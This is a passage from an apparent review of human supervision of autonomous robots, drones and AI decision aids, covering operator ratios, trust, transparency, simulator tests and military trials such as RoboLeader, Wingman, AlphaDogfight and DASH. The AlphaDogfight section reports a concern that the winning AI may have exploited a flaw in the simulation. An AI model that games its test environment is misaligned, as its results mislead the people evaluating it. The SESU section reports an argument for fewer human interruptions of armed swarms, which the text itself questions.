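Olsen and Wood switched to activity time, which runs from a command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. They divided it by interaction time to get the number of robots. If a robot keeps working during the interaction, its activity time is neglect time plus interaction time, and the result matches the basic formula's. If it stands still, the result in the example is 5. The "+ 1" in the basic formula represents the vehicle the operator is currently dealing with, which may not be doing anything useful.

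Interaction time is even harder to measure, because the operator spends most of it thinking. It includes choosing which robot to help, remembering what that robot was doing and working out a solution, as well as giving the command. Olsen and Wood expect it to grow with the number of robots, because the operator has more robots to check and more situations to remember. Using a value measured with two robots would then overestimate an operator's capacity to manage ten.

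The researchers used simulated robots partly because the experiments would have needed 15 real ones. They also argued that a robot's physical characteristics should not change the laws of how people interact with it. That may be right, but those characteristics change the times that go into the formula. A real robot whose wheels slip will need help sooner than a simulated one, so an estimate based on the simulation will be too high.

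Observed limits on how many vehicles one person can manage vary between studies. In their review *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (2010), Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini cite a simulation in which people could manage up to 16 missiles before their performance declined, and studies of air traffic control that found a limit of about 17 aircraft. Other studies found lower limits for drones, especially when operators had to do more of the work by hand. A single figure for the number of drones one person can manage means little without a description of the drones, the task and the performance that counts as good enough.

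### RoboLeader

One way to let an operator control more vehicles is to have software direct them, so that the operator deals mainly with the software. The US Army Research Laboratory tested this idea with RoboLeader, a program that plans routes for a team of robots and can submit the routes to the operator for approval.

In the first experiment, which Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2010) describe in *RoboLeader*, 30 people from the Orlando area used simulated robots to look for ten armed insurgents and ten improvised bombs. Each person completed one mission with four robots and another with eight. Six times in each mission, a robot needed a different route because of an obstacle or a new intelligence report. One group had to notice this and draw the new route themselves, while the other received a proposed route from RoboLeader, which they could accept or change.

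People with RoboLeader finished in 20.7 minutes on average, about 13 per cent less than the 23.8 minutes the others took. They did not find significantly more targets, and the two groups did not differ significantly in workload or situation awareness.

The number of robots affected the search more than RoboLeader's help did. With eight robots instead of four, people without RoboLeader found 5.0 insurgents instead of 6.7, and people with it found 5.5 instead of 7.0. Average scores on five questions about the situation fell from about 2.4 to 1.3, and workload rose from 64 to 69 out of 100. The robots could not recognise targets, so doubling their number meant one person had to watch twice as many video feeds. RoboLeader automated the route planning, but the need to watch the feeds was what limited performance.

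People with RoboLeader also enlarged the robots' video images less often. Chen and colleagues call this complacency, but how often people enlarged an image was not significantly related to how many targets they found. Chen and colleagues also do not describe deliberately adding errors to RoboLeader's proposals, so people may have skipped checks that did not help them.

In a later experiment, *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Operator's Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (2011), Chen, Barnes and Kenny made RoboLeader either 60 or 90 per cent reliable. One version tended to raise false alarms and another tended to miss events. The type of error affected target detection, route editing and situation awareness, all of which involve a lot of visual searching. A single reliability figure therefore does not fully describe the autonomy, since two programs that are both right 90 per cent of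 the time can place different demands on the operator.

*The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2013) varied how much the RoboLeader agent helped the operator. Thirty people each supervised a convoy of their own crewed vehicle, a drone and a ground robot, while watching camera images for armed civilians and vehicles. They did this once with no help, once with RoboLeader keeping the vehicles the right distance apart, and once with RoboLeader also proposing new routes. The researchers call the last condition "fully autonomous", although the operator still had to approve each route.

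| Average result | No help | Spacing only | Spacing and routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 54.6% | 65.3% | 63.5% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 69.1 | 55.2 | 47.5 |
| Situation questions answered correctly | 70.7% | 76.0% | 76.7% |

Workload fell with each increase in automation. Target detection improved when RoboLeader took over the spacing, but did not improve further when it also proposed routes. The differences in situation awareness were not statistically significant.

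The effect of RoboLeader's help varied with people's spatial orientation. Those who did well on a test of this skill answered 84 per cent of the situation questions correctly without help, and RoboLeader did not improve their scores. Those who did badly answered only 57 per cent correctly without help, but came close to the first group when RoboLeader assisted them. The people with good spatial orientation also found the most targets when RoboLeader handled only the spacing, and did less well with the highest level of help. These comparisons involve 15 people in each group and are among many that the researchers made, so they need repeating. If they hold, testing a system on volunteers with average spatial skills could lead designers to choose more automation than specially selected operators need.

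### A software pilot in a crew of three

RoboLeader works between the operator and the robots. In *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*, McNeese, Demir, Cooke and Myers (2018) instead made the software one of three members of a simulated drone crew. A navigator planned the route, a photographer took pictures of targets, and a pilot controlled the drone's altitude and speed. The three communicated by text message.

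The navigator, pilot and photographer had to coordinate closely on every target. The navigator told the pilot about the restrictions at the next waypoint, and the pilot and photographer agreed on an altitude and speed that suited the camera. The drone could move on once the photographer reported a good picture, so a late report wasted time.

The researchers compared ten crews with a software pilot, ten with an inexperienced human pilot, and ten whose pilot was an experimenter who knew the task well and passed on information at the right moments. The navigator and photographer were always ordinary participants. The software pilot could read and write messages, and it used ACT-R, a computer model of how people remember, pay attention and decide.

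It could not communicate as flexibly as a person. Teammates had to write to it clearly because it could fail to understand abbreviations, misspellings and ambiguous wording. It was also poor at anticipating what they would need to know.

Crews with the software pilot scored as well over whole missions as crews with an inexperienced human pilot, but they dealt with individual targets less efficiently. Crews with the expert experimenter did best on most measures. Matching a beginner at a complicated job was a considerable achievement for the software, but it is weaker evidence that a real crew could replace its pilot with the program, since a real pilot's skill would be closer to the experimenter's than to the beginner's. With ten crews of each kind, the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference in mission scores.

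Demir, McNeese and Cooke (2017) examined the messages in *Team situation awareness within the context of human-autonomy teaming*. They distinguished "pushing" information (sending it before anyone asks) from "pulling" it (asking for it). Crews that pushed more information had better situation awareness and performed better. Crews with the software pilot did less of both than all-human crews. The humans' behaviour contributed to this difference, so a test that examined only the program's messages would have missed some of the program's effect on the crew.

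Some of the program's limits are out of date because current language models can easily read misspelled and abbreviated messages. Deciding when to send a message is a different skill. A model could answer every question perfectly and still leave the photographer waiting for an altitude, or it could send so many unneeded messages that the photographer misses the altitude.

In later experiments, the group planted failures and had a hidden experimenter play the software pilot. A display might stop working, the pilot might misunderstand or behave oddly, or an attacker might interfere with the system. In *Trust and Team Performance in Human–Autonomy Teaming*, McNeese, Demir, Chiou and Cooke (2021) report that trust in the supposed software fell over time in low-, medium- and high-performing crews. It was lowest in the low-performing crews, whose members also trusted their human teammates less.

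As in Freedy and colleagues' experiment with the armed robot, these ratings may partly reflect how well the mission was going. Poor performance could lower trust, or low trust could cause poor performance by discouraging people from sharing information. To separate these explanations, experimenters could give some crews a failure that the pilot caused and others an equally serious failure clearly unrelated to the pilot. If trust in the pilot fell equally in both groups, the ratings would mostly reflect how the mission had gone.

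### Showing the plan, the reasons and the uncertainty

If operators misjudge software because they can't see what it is doing, a natural remedy is to show them more, which researchers call transparency. A drone's display might show only the recommended route, the route and the reason for choosing it, or both of these along with the predicted outcome and how uncertain that prediction is.

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants directed a mixed group of simulated vehicles. For each mission, software recommended a first-choice plan and an alternative. The first choice was wrong in three of the eight missions because the operator had information that the software lacked, such as the commander's intentions. As the display showed more of the software's reasoning and uncertainty, participants chose better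 and trusted the software more. Their response times and workload did not increase.

The RoboLeader team found that more information can also make things worse. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), 60 people each guided a convoy through three missions. RoboLeader recommended a route change 18 times and was wrong six times. One group saw only the recommendation, a second also saw the reason for it, and a third saw both, along with how many hours old the underlying report was.

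People who saw the reasons accepted fewer wrong recommendations, so their reliance better matched RoboLeader's performance. People who also saw the age of the reports lost some of this benefit. They accepted more wrong recommendations, and their trust was less well calibrated.

A report's age is relevant, but an operator can't decide what to do from the age alone. An ambush reported six hours ago may have dispersed or still be in place. Stating how often reports of that age turn out to be wrong would probably be more useful, but a military unit may not have the data to do so.

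In a second experiment, participants could also see possible dangers on the alternative route, which the first group could not. RoboLeader's reasons then had little effect on complacency. This makes sense, because an operator who can compare the two routes on the map needs an explanation less. Transparency probably helps most when the software has relevant information that the operator cannot easily check. Showing the age of the reports again seemed to do harm, since people who saw it decided faster and performed worse.

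People may accept bad advice because they are complacent or because they are overwhelmed. In *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) conclude from eye movements and responses that people who saw no reasons for the agent's recommendations were probably complacent, whereas those who saw the most information were more likely overwhelmed. A log of accepted recommendations would look much the same in either case, even though complacent operators need a reason to check the advice and overwhelmed operators need less to read.

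The evidence on workload is mixed as well. Mercado and colleagues found no increase, while Wright, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect On Operator Workload*, report increased effort and more complacent behaviour. The effect on workload presumably depends on whether the extra information is something the operator already wants to know. A line on the map showing where the drone will go next may save the pilot from working it out, whereas a paragraph about sensor readings gives the pilot more to read.

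Telling operators how confident the software is may not help them catch its mistakes. The title of a 2024 article on choosing the best uncrewed vehicle for a task gives its main finding: *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use, but automation confidence information does not*. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports a similar result from two 2025 experiments. Explaining beforehand which features of the task the software used made people follow its advice more and perform better, but displaying its confidence alongside each recommendation had no benefit.

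A drone's confidence display can be informative without improving the pilot's decisions. Suppose a drone labels 100 vehicles and gets 80 right. It marks 70 labels as high-confidence, of which 60 are right, and 30 as low-confidence, of which 20 are right. The display is informative because 86 per cent of the high-confidence labels are right, compared with 67 per cent of the low-confidence ones. But a pilot who would be right only 60 per cent of the time working alone should still accept every label. The display can improve decisions only if the pilot is more accurate than the drone on the low-confidence cases, or can use the warning to get a closer look.

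Trust and compliance were also only weakly correlated in the 2025 experiments, so a display that raises trust scores may have little effect on whether people comply.

Language models can write pages of reasoning, whereas RoboLeader's messages were short. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) describes an experiment on how such explanations affect people's judgement. Participants predicted whether a company would hire a candidate, after seeing ten of its past decisions. They made a first prediction alone and a final one after seeing an AI's recommendation, which came with no reasoning, brief reasoning or extensive reasoning. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision. Seeing the reasoning made them trust the AI more, but also led them to neglect things they knew that the AI did not.

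The hiring result bears on the case for keeping a person in charge of drones, although the two tasks are very different. In Mercado and colleagues' missions, the operator was useful because the software had no information about the commander's intentions. A persuasive explanation based on incomplete information could lead an operator to overlook a fact that should change the decision. A virtual test can check for this by giving operators one decisive fact that the software lacks and counting how often they still act on that fact as the software's explanations get longer.

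### Moral decisions in simulated triage

*Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa et al., 2021) studied whether people kept "meaningful human control" over decisions that involve moral choices. The term roughly means enough control for a person to be accountable for what the software does. In a simulation of medical triage, health-care professionals worked with a software agent to decide who would get care. They were under time pressure and had too few resources to follow the medical guidelines for every patient.

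The researchers tried three ways of dividing the work, each giving the software more independence than the last. In the first, the software advised and the professional decided. In the second, the professional and the software each handled some of the patients. In the third, the software made the decisions itself, guided by moral preferences the professional had stated beforehand.

The professionals found the task believable. They felt in control when they soon saw the consequences of their choices, but less in control and less responsible when the consequences came much later. This is a serious problem for any scheme in which people state their values in advance, because they may feel little connection between an answer they gave before the shift and a patient refused a bed during it.

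The software could explain its decisions, but the professionals made little use of the explanations during the task, perhaps because they were short of time or trusted the software too much. In interviews afterwards, they said the explanations were useful. Designers who rely on such interviews could add a feature that users seldom use.

The study shows more about whether people feel in control than whether they are, since a person may feel in charge while approving everything the software proposes, or feel powerless even when it follows their wishes exactly. Researchers could test control more directly by having the software occasionally make a decision that conflicts with the professional's stated values, then recording whether the professional notices and reverses it in time.

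### Teammate or tool

Researchers disagree about whether an autonomous system is a teammate or a tool. In their survey *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), Chen, Yoon and colleagues write that machines must act as "effective teammates rather than mere tools". The usual argument for calling the system a teammate is that it and its operator depend on each other's actions, so they need timely communication and a shared understanding of the task, as a human team does.

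A simulation by Stubbs and colleagues, described in the Army review by Chen and colleagues, supports this view. People worked with distant exploration robots, some with the help of a "robot proxy", software that assisted with planning and supervised the less capable robots. Those with the proxy felt that they were collaborating more, understood the robots' abilities better and explored more efficiently. The drone-crew experiments also support this view, because the software pilot was as weak at coordinating with people as it was at flying.

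Groom and Nass (2007) argue in *Can robots be teammates?* that robots lack qualities that people need in a teammate, including humanlike mental models and a sense of self. They recommend designing robots to complement people instead of imitating them. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman similarly argues in *Human-Centered AI* (2022) that the teammate metaphor leads designers to copy human behaviour when they could build powerful tools that people control. He also thinks the metaphor obscures who is responsible when something goes wrong.

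Much of the dispute comes from using "teammate" to imply both coordination and responsibility. A drone that warns the pilot before it changes course is coordinating well whether or not it is called a teammate, but the word is a helpful reminder to test for that. The critics have the better argument about responsibility. Unlike a human wingman, a drone cannot face a court martial for attacking the wrong target, so the people who built it, approved it and sent it on the mission have to answer for the attack.

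Participants may also give software more credit, or rate it more politely, when experimenters call it a "teammate" rather than a "route planner". Experimenters could measure this by giving two groups the same software under different names. Until they do, it is safer to use a neutral name in the instructions and to judge the software by what the crew achieves with it. Field evidence is also scarce. Chen, Yoon and colleagues cite a review of 76 studies of human-autonomy teams, most of which took place in laboratories and had limited relevance to real operations.

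## Tests with professional crews in aviation and military simulators

Professional crews bring the habits of their job into the simulator. Pilots and air traffic controllers use set phrases and read back instructions. Gunners wait for a fire command. An experienced officer may reject a plan that would fail in practice, even if it breaks no rule. Unlike a test with students, a virtual test with these crews can show whether the autonomous system fits how they actually work.

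Tests with professional crews usually make it harder to tell what caused the results, though. Professional crews are scarce, and organisers who have them for only a few days may have every crew use the new system, which leaves no crews working without it for comparison. Much of the published information also comes from the company that built the system or the service that wants to buy it.

### One supervisor for three air taxis

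Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary, is developing a four-passenger air taxi with no cockpit. A supervisor on the ground will monitor it, and flights will cost less if each supervisor can handle several aircraft. In July 2026, Wisk (2026) announced that it had tested a ratio of one supervisor to three aircraft in a simulation with NASA.

The test linked Wisk's laboratory in Mountain View, California, to Future Flight Central, NASA's full-scale airport simulator at the nearby Ames Research Center. The simulated air taxis flew set routes between Moffett Federal Airfield and San Martin Airport, alongside conventional traffic. Brinkmann reports in the magazine *Aerospace America* that the airports are about 65 kilometres apart and that the simulations took four days. Wisk provided the supervisors and NASA the air traffic controllers, who used their existing tools and procedures.

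Real controllers make this test harder than most laboratory experiments. Controllers and pilots talk by radio, one at a time. A supervisor who is slow to answer for one aircraft may miss a call to another, and the controller may then have to move other traffic out of the way.

The two organisations wrote routine scenarios and scenarios in which something went wrong. In some of the latter, an aircraft had to abandon its approach and land elsewhere. In others, one supervisor had to handle more than one emergency at a time. The scenarios with simultaneous emergencies are the most useful, because a different pilot would handle each emergency if every aircraft had its own pilot.

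Wisk says the teams measured radio response times, delays in completing tasks, situation awareness and workload. They measured workload with NASA-TLX and the Bedford Workload Scale, on which a pilot answers a few yes-or-no questions to reach a rating from 1 to 10. The Bedford scale suits this test because it rates how much spare capacity the pilot had, and a supervisor needs spare capacity to handle a second emergency.

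Wisk has not published any of these measurements or the number of supervisors, controllers or runs. It declined to tell Brinkmann how many flights it simulated at a time or per day. It also does not describe any runs with one, two or four aircraft per supervisor. Without such runs, even complete workload scores would not show how much the third aircraft added to a supervisor's workload. NASA does not appear to have published its own account of the test. In its overview of the wider research, NASA says only that one pilot "could potentially manage multiple aircraft remotely" (quoted in Ryan, 2026, *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft*).

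Wisk says that the simulation "substantiates the feasibility" of the ratio. That is plausible, but showing that the ratio is safe would take far more flights. If, for example, the four days included 120 flights and no supervisor made a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as one flight in 40.

Another NASA centre, Langley in Virginia, had presented related research in January 2026. According to Aerospace America, researchers there showed operators static mock-ups of a ten-vehicle display. The operators thought monitoring ten vehicles would leave them much less attention for the rest of the control station. The researchers concluded that going from four vehicles to ten "would fundamentally change the task" and probably require a new display.

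A consultant who attended the presentation took this to mean that more than four aircraft would be a problem, and Brinkmann's later article repeats that figure. But comparing four aircraft with ten cannot show whether the difficulty starts at five or at nine, and opinions about a still picture are weak evidence of performance. The Langley team also flew five real drones at once, but each supervisor watched only one. Michael Politowicz, one of the researchers, said that how many drones one person can monitor depends on what the operator has to do, and that the number for one kind of operation may not apply to another.

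### Soldiers who keep interrupting

Some Army researchers worry that soldiers will interfere with capable robots. The Army and DARPA, the US Defense Department's advanced research agency, put real soldiers in charge of simulated robots in the System-of-Systems Enhanced Small Unit (SESU) programme. The simulation represented a future company of 200 to 300 soldiers with large numbers of drones and ground robots. A soldier would give a swarm its mission, and the robots would organise themselves, recognise threats and deal with them.

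Breaking Defense's *Let Your Robots Off The Leash* reports how an expert on the programme described the result at an Army conference: "the humans constantly want to interrupt them". The article gives three reasons why this could lose a battle. A person takes a long time, by a computer's standards, to look at a picture and approve a shot. The robot can do nothing if an enemy jams the radio link it needs for approval. Soldiers who direct every move will also prevent the software from using tactics that no person would have thought of.

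The article doesn't name the expert, because the conference rules did not allow it, and it doesn't give the number of soldiers, missions or interruptions. More importantly, it doesn't report how many interruptions were mistakes. Suppose soldiers interrupt a swarm 40 times, preventing ten errors with ten of the interruptions and losing 15 seconds on each of the other 30, or seven and a half minutes in total. The lost time is worthwhile if the errors are attacks on friendly troops, but not if they are slightly longer routes. Replaying the missions without the interruptions would show whether the interruptions were worthwhile.

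The simulation also radically simplified the robots' surroundings, which let them recognise threats reliably. The expert acknowledged that AI could not yet do this in the real world. Soldiers who have seen real sensors fail have good reason to check, so some of what looked like micromanagement may have been a sensible habit from outside the simulator.

### Wingman on the firing range

The Army's Wingman programme paired a crewed Humvee with an armed robotic one. The commander, the robot's driver, its gunner and a scout with a long-range sensor worked in the crewed vehicle. The robot could follow a planned route or take direct steering commands. Its software could help aim the gun, but the gunner always pulled the trigger.

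*US Army Wingman Joint Capability Technology Demonstration (JCTD)* (Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues, 2019) describes the first week in which service members operated the system, in October 2018 at Fort Benning, Georgia. Four soldiers formed one crew and four Marines the other, and an engineer drove the crewed vehicle for both. The crews trained in a classroom and on a tabletop simulator that ran the vehicles' own software, then moved to a real range, where they practised without ammunition, with blanks and finally with live rounds.

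The complaints about trust came from the range. Several crew members said that losing the connection to the robot damaged their trust in it, and some felt unsafe around the weapon because it was unreliable. The sight jumped when the gunner armed the gun, and the gun sometimes misfired and once kept firing after the gunner released the safety switch. The robot's driver also once reversed at maximum sensitivity and nearly hit a safety vehicle.

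The simulator had not prepared the crews for much of what they met on the range. The gunner trained with a gamepad because the real control handle was not available. The scout's handle sprang back to the centre when released, unlike the real one. In the simulator, software could swing the gun towards a target the scout had marked. Both crews found this very helpful and wanted it on the range, but the engineers had not activated it on the real vehicle because it aimed at the wrong height. One participant warned that overtraining on a single scenario can build too much confidence, and others asked to practise with faults such as a lost connection.

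Each run on the range consisted of seven engagements worth up to 100 points each. These were the scores on the last day:

| Crew | Dry run | Live rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 677 | 563 |
| Marines | 579 | 327 |

Both crews did worse with live rounds than in the dry runs, even though the task should have been easier because the robot stayed still while its gun was loaded. Faults in the weapon explain at least part of the drop. The dry runs may also have overstated how well the crews did, because without bullets the commander had to judge when they had hit a target.

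With live rounds, the soldiers scored 236 points more than the Marines using the same equipment. If only one crew had used an improved display, nobody could have told whether a gap that large came from the display or from the crews themselves. But two crews were enough to find a gun that jumped and a handle that sprang back, because engineers need to see such a fault only once to know it exists. The week's results are therefore much more useful as a list of things to fix than as a measurement of trust. Schaefer and colleagues report no trust scores from either the simulator or the range, so readers can't tell how far the crews' trust fell between the two.

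In 2024 the Army tested how many soldiers a platoon needs to operate four robotic combat vehicles. It had planned on two control vehicles, each carrying a driver and two pairs of soldiers. Each pair would operate one robot remotely. Earlier tests that year at Fort Irwin, California, had suggested this would be enough. In late July, a cavalry unit tried the arrangement on reconnaissance and security missions, using stand-ins for the future robots. The platoon needed a third control vehicle, according to Breaking Defense's *More soldiers, control vehicles may be required*.

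If the third vehicle also carried five soldiers, which the Army did not confirm, the platoon used 15 people for four robots. Wisk wants one person for three aircraft. Most of the difference probably comes from the autonomy and the task, since Wisk's aircraft fly themselves along known routes, while the Army's robots needed people to drive them across rough country. The live trial therefore does not contradict SESU, whose simulated robots needed much less help. It shows that the number of operators in a simulation depends on assumptions about the robots' abilities, and that an army that recruits on those assumptions may end up with too few people.

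### What the AlphaDogfight pilot was up against

In the AlphaDogfight Trials of August 2020, AI programs from eight organisations flew simulated F-16s against each other. DARPA organised the contest, and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulation. The winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, then won all five fights against a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course, call sign Banger.

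DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), in *AlphaDogfight Trials*, report that Banger wore a virtual-reality headset that showed an enlarged enemy aircraft and its distance, relative altitude and closing speed. The designers meant this to match the information the AI received, but the AI got exact figures directly from the simulation, whereas Banger had to find and read them in the middle of a fight. DeMay and colleagues list the AI's "perfect state information" among the contest's unrealistic features. In a real dogfight, each side would have to estimate the other's position from what it could see and what its sensors detected.

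The fights started from neutral positions at various altitudes. According to *AI Versus Ace*, a newsletter account, both sides could use only the guns in the aircraft's nose, and the AI could not learn during the contest. Banger could, and lasted longest in the fifth fight by using aggressive manoeuvres to prolong it. Heron's program won mainly through very accurate shots as the two aircraft first flew towards each other. A pilot in a real aircraft may be reluctant to fly straight at an enemy because of the danger of a collision, which is absent in a simulator.

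Dan Javorsek, the Air Force officer who managed the programme for DARPA, warned that the AI might also have exploited a flaw in the simulation, "latching onto some weird digital artifact" that nobody had considered (The Next Web, *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight*, 2020). Five wins out of five are good evidence that the program was better than this pilot under these rules, since an evenly matched opponent would have only a 1 in 32 chance of winning all five. They are much weaker evidence of how it would perform against other pilots or in real aircraft.

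The contest also required different skills from those of a wingman, because a good opponent is hard to predict and a wingman's own side must be able to anticipate what it will do. Heron's program never had to explain a plan, accept an order or hand back control, and nobody depended on it, so the contest could not measure reliance.

DeMay and colleagues suggest that the results could help build people's confidence in automated counterparts. The results may build confidence in the program's shooting, but a pilot who was certain it would win any gunfight could still refuse to fly beside it because it charges head-on at other aircraft.

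### Measuring a pilot's trust in the air

DARPA's next programme, Air Combat Evolution, studied trust. *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (Javorsek, 2022) outlines one of its methods. The pilot acts as a mission commander while the aircraft conducts a partly automated dogfight, and an eye tracker on the helmet records how the pilot divides attention between the two. A pilot who trusts the autonomy should spend more time commanding the mission and less time watching the fight.

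Highland, Schnell and colleagues, in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, tried this kind of measurement in real flight. Nine pilots did a mission manager's task while monitoring an autonomous agent that controlled their own aircraft in a dogfight. The researchers recorded eye movements, workload and task performance during the flight. Because a real aircraft provides the physical forces and some of the danger that a simulator lacks, the study partly answers the objection that people in a simulator have nothing to lose.

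The measurements could not yet show whether a pilot's trust was justified. Highland and colleagues leave distinguishing appropriate trust from overtrust and undertrust to future work. Researchers would have to compare where the pilot looked with how well the autonomy was flying at that moment, because the eye-tracking record is the same whether a pilot looks away for ten seconds during a safe turn or during a dive towards the ground.

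Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tested a system that helps pilots divide their attention. With it, pilots performed better overall, reported less workload and trusted the autonomy more. A real aircraft flew the combat manoeuvres, but the autonomous agents' control of it was simulated. In Loper and Sitterle's notation, the natural code would be (1, 1, 0), for a real pilot, a real aircraft and simulated autonomy, which is another combination their scheme leaves out. Researchers can use this arrangement to test a pilot's reactions in the air before anyone has to rely on the software. They cannot use it to tell whether the pilots' extra trust would be appropriate for the real software, which may fly better or worse than the simulated agents.

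### Simulated drone wingmen

The US Air Force calls its planned drone wingmen "collaborative combat aircraft". *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) is the simulator study closest to the pilot-and-drone example. In it, 14 military pilots and 14 people with almost no flying experience each commanded four of these drones from an F-16 simulator. Both researchers work for CAE, which makes simulators and paid for the study.

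Each participant flew four missions of up to 15 minutes to find and destroy air defences. Every mission had five signals, each from either a real target or a decoy. The drones combined their sensor readings into a confidence score, and participants were to treat any signal that scored above 80 per cent as a target. They could also check the readings of individual drones. An experimenter chose which scores would be misleading. After each decision by the participant, a message showed whether the signal had come from a target or a decoy. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 on a tablet, which blinked if they had not done so for 45 seconds.

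Average trust was 3.82 in the two missions where the advice was good or started well, and 2.37 in the two where it was bad or started badly. Participants also followed more recommendations and identified more signals correctly in the better missions. Some of the improvement in identification is to be expected, because anyone who follows correct advice gets the right answer. Trust on Schaefer's Trust Perception Scale had a correlation of 0.41 with identification accuracy, but this is hard to interpret because good advice would raise both even if trust had no effect on anyone's decisions.

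Scielzo and Lin conclude that early accuracy anchored trust, which did not change significantly when the advice later improved or got worse. They base this on trust ratings averaged over whole missions, but by their account the first three of the five recommendations came before the change. The averages would therefore lean towards the early advice even if trust followed every recommendation. Comparing the ratings just before and just after the change would be a better test. The paper also contradicts itself about which recommendations were wrong in two of the missions. The trust scores fit only the description in the results, not the one in the design table.

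The pilots rated their willingness to trust technology at 3.96 out of 5, compared with 3.58 for the novices. The difference might reflect years of relying on aircraft systems, but the pilots were also about 17 years older on average. The realistic cockpit's metal shell blocked the wireless signal from the participants' wrist sensors, so the researchers lost much of the data. They found a statistically significant change in heart rate around the messages that revealed the truth, but it was less than a tenth of the ordinary variation.

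All the missions included drones, so the study cannot show whether pilots do better with them than without them. About half of the recommendations were wrong, which is far more than any air force would accept. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* describes a separate study with an error rate somewhat closer to that of real service. In each of six scenarios, pilots monitored four drones and picked one to strike a ground target. Four scenarios included an unreliable drone and two did not, so pilots could not assume there would always be one.

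### AI assistance for battle managers

Battle managers direct many aircraft and weapons at once. In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments in Las Vegas, called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), to test whether AI tools could help them. Software companies and a military team built the tools during each event, and serving operators used them in simulated battles. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* (2025) describes the first event as a two-week experiment with American and Canadian operators.

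The published results come from four main accounts. SIGNAL Media's *Air Force Accelerates Battlefield Decisions With Human-Machine Teaming* is the best account of the first experiment. *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), from the Department of War (formerly the Defense Department), covers the second. Two accounts cover the third. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) is an official article, and Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) contains an interview with the project's director, Colonel John Ohlund.

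| | DASH 1 | DASH 2 | DASH 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Decide which actions are possible | Match weapons to targets | Write whole plans |
| Reported gain | Decisions seven times faster; three times as many valid solutions | 30 times as many options; accuracy about the same | 97% of the best tool's plans valid; plans in under a minute |
| Baseline | Operators without tools | Operators without tools | Operators' own plans: 48% valid, about 19 minutes |
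| Number of crews | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Who assessed it | Air Force project team | Air Force Research Laboratory collected the operator data | Air Force |

DASH has an advantage over the Wisk test because it included a baseline. But in the first experiment, every operator worked through similar scenarios, first without the tools and then with them. Practice may explain some of the improvement, although practice alone is unlikely to make anyone seven times faster.

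Most of the headline figures, including the 30-fold increase in options in DASH 2 and the 97 per cent in DASH 3, also describe the software's output rather than the people using it. The exception is the sevenfold gain in speed, which SIGNAL Media attributes to the human-machine team. The Air Force has not published the most important figure for human-machine teaming, which is the share of valid plans among those that operators chose with a tool's help.

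The comparison in DASH 3 also put the human operators at a disadvantage. It set the 97 per cent for the best of several tools against the 48 per cent for the operators in general. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the organisers deliberately took operators outside their normal training, for example by asking them to protect a drifting Navy ship. The operators had to absorb about 20 pages of new material and solve the problems within an hour, using unclassified approximations of their usual networks and data. The company with the best tool had reformatted all the spreadsheets and text beforehand so that its software could read them. Air Force staff who wanted the experiments to succeed judged the plans, and none of the accounts mentions hiding from them which plans came from people.

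Too many options can burden an operator. In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At about 300 solutions per problem, an operator who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes to read the solutions to a single problem. The operator will have to let the software rank the options and look only at the first few. How well this works depends on the quality of the ranking, which a count of options does not measure.

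Henley reports that operators came to trust the tools as DASH 3 went on, and quotes a lieutenant who was sceptical at first but later called some of the output "80% solutions". That sounds like reasonable trust in a helpful first draft, but it is unknown whether the operators would have caught a convincing plan that sent a tanker to the wrong place, because the organisers saw no hallucinations (plausible but false output) during the experiment and the accounts mention no planted errors.

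The later experiments may produce better evidence. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, whose squadron hosts the series, told SIGNAL Media in *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* that a new tool has to be measured against something to show that it helps. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a more recent DASH event in which a joint crew under a Space Force leader did baseline runs, then runs with the companies' tools. Software from the Air Force Research Laboratory assessed both kinds of run as they happened, which should make the scoring more consistent. The Air Force has not published the scores.

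## Comparisons of the same task in virtual and real settings

Some researchers have run the same task with real robots or vehicles and again with simulated ones to see whether people behave the same way.

### Absolute and relative validity

A simulator has absolute validity for a measurement if it gives the same values as the real setting. It has relative validity if it gives the same direction or ranking of effects, even if the values differ.

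Suppose experimenters time how long pilots take to notice that their drone has left its planned route. They test three displays in a simulator and again in real aircraft, with these invented results:

| Display | Simulator | Real aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Drone's position only | 6.0 s | 9.0 s |
| Position and planned route | 4.5 s | 7.0 s |
| Position, planned route and warning tone | 3.0 s | 5.5 s |

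The simulator ranks the displays correctly, but its times are 2.5 to 3 seconds too short. An air force could use it to choose the best display. But if the air force required pilots to notice within five seconds, it would wrongly approve the second and third displays, with which pilots would take more than five seconds outside the simulator.

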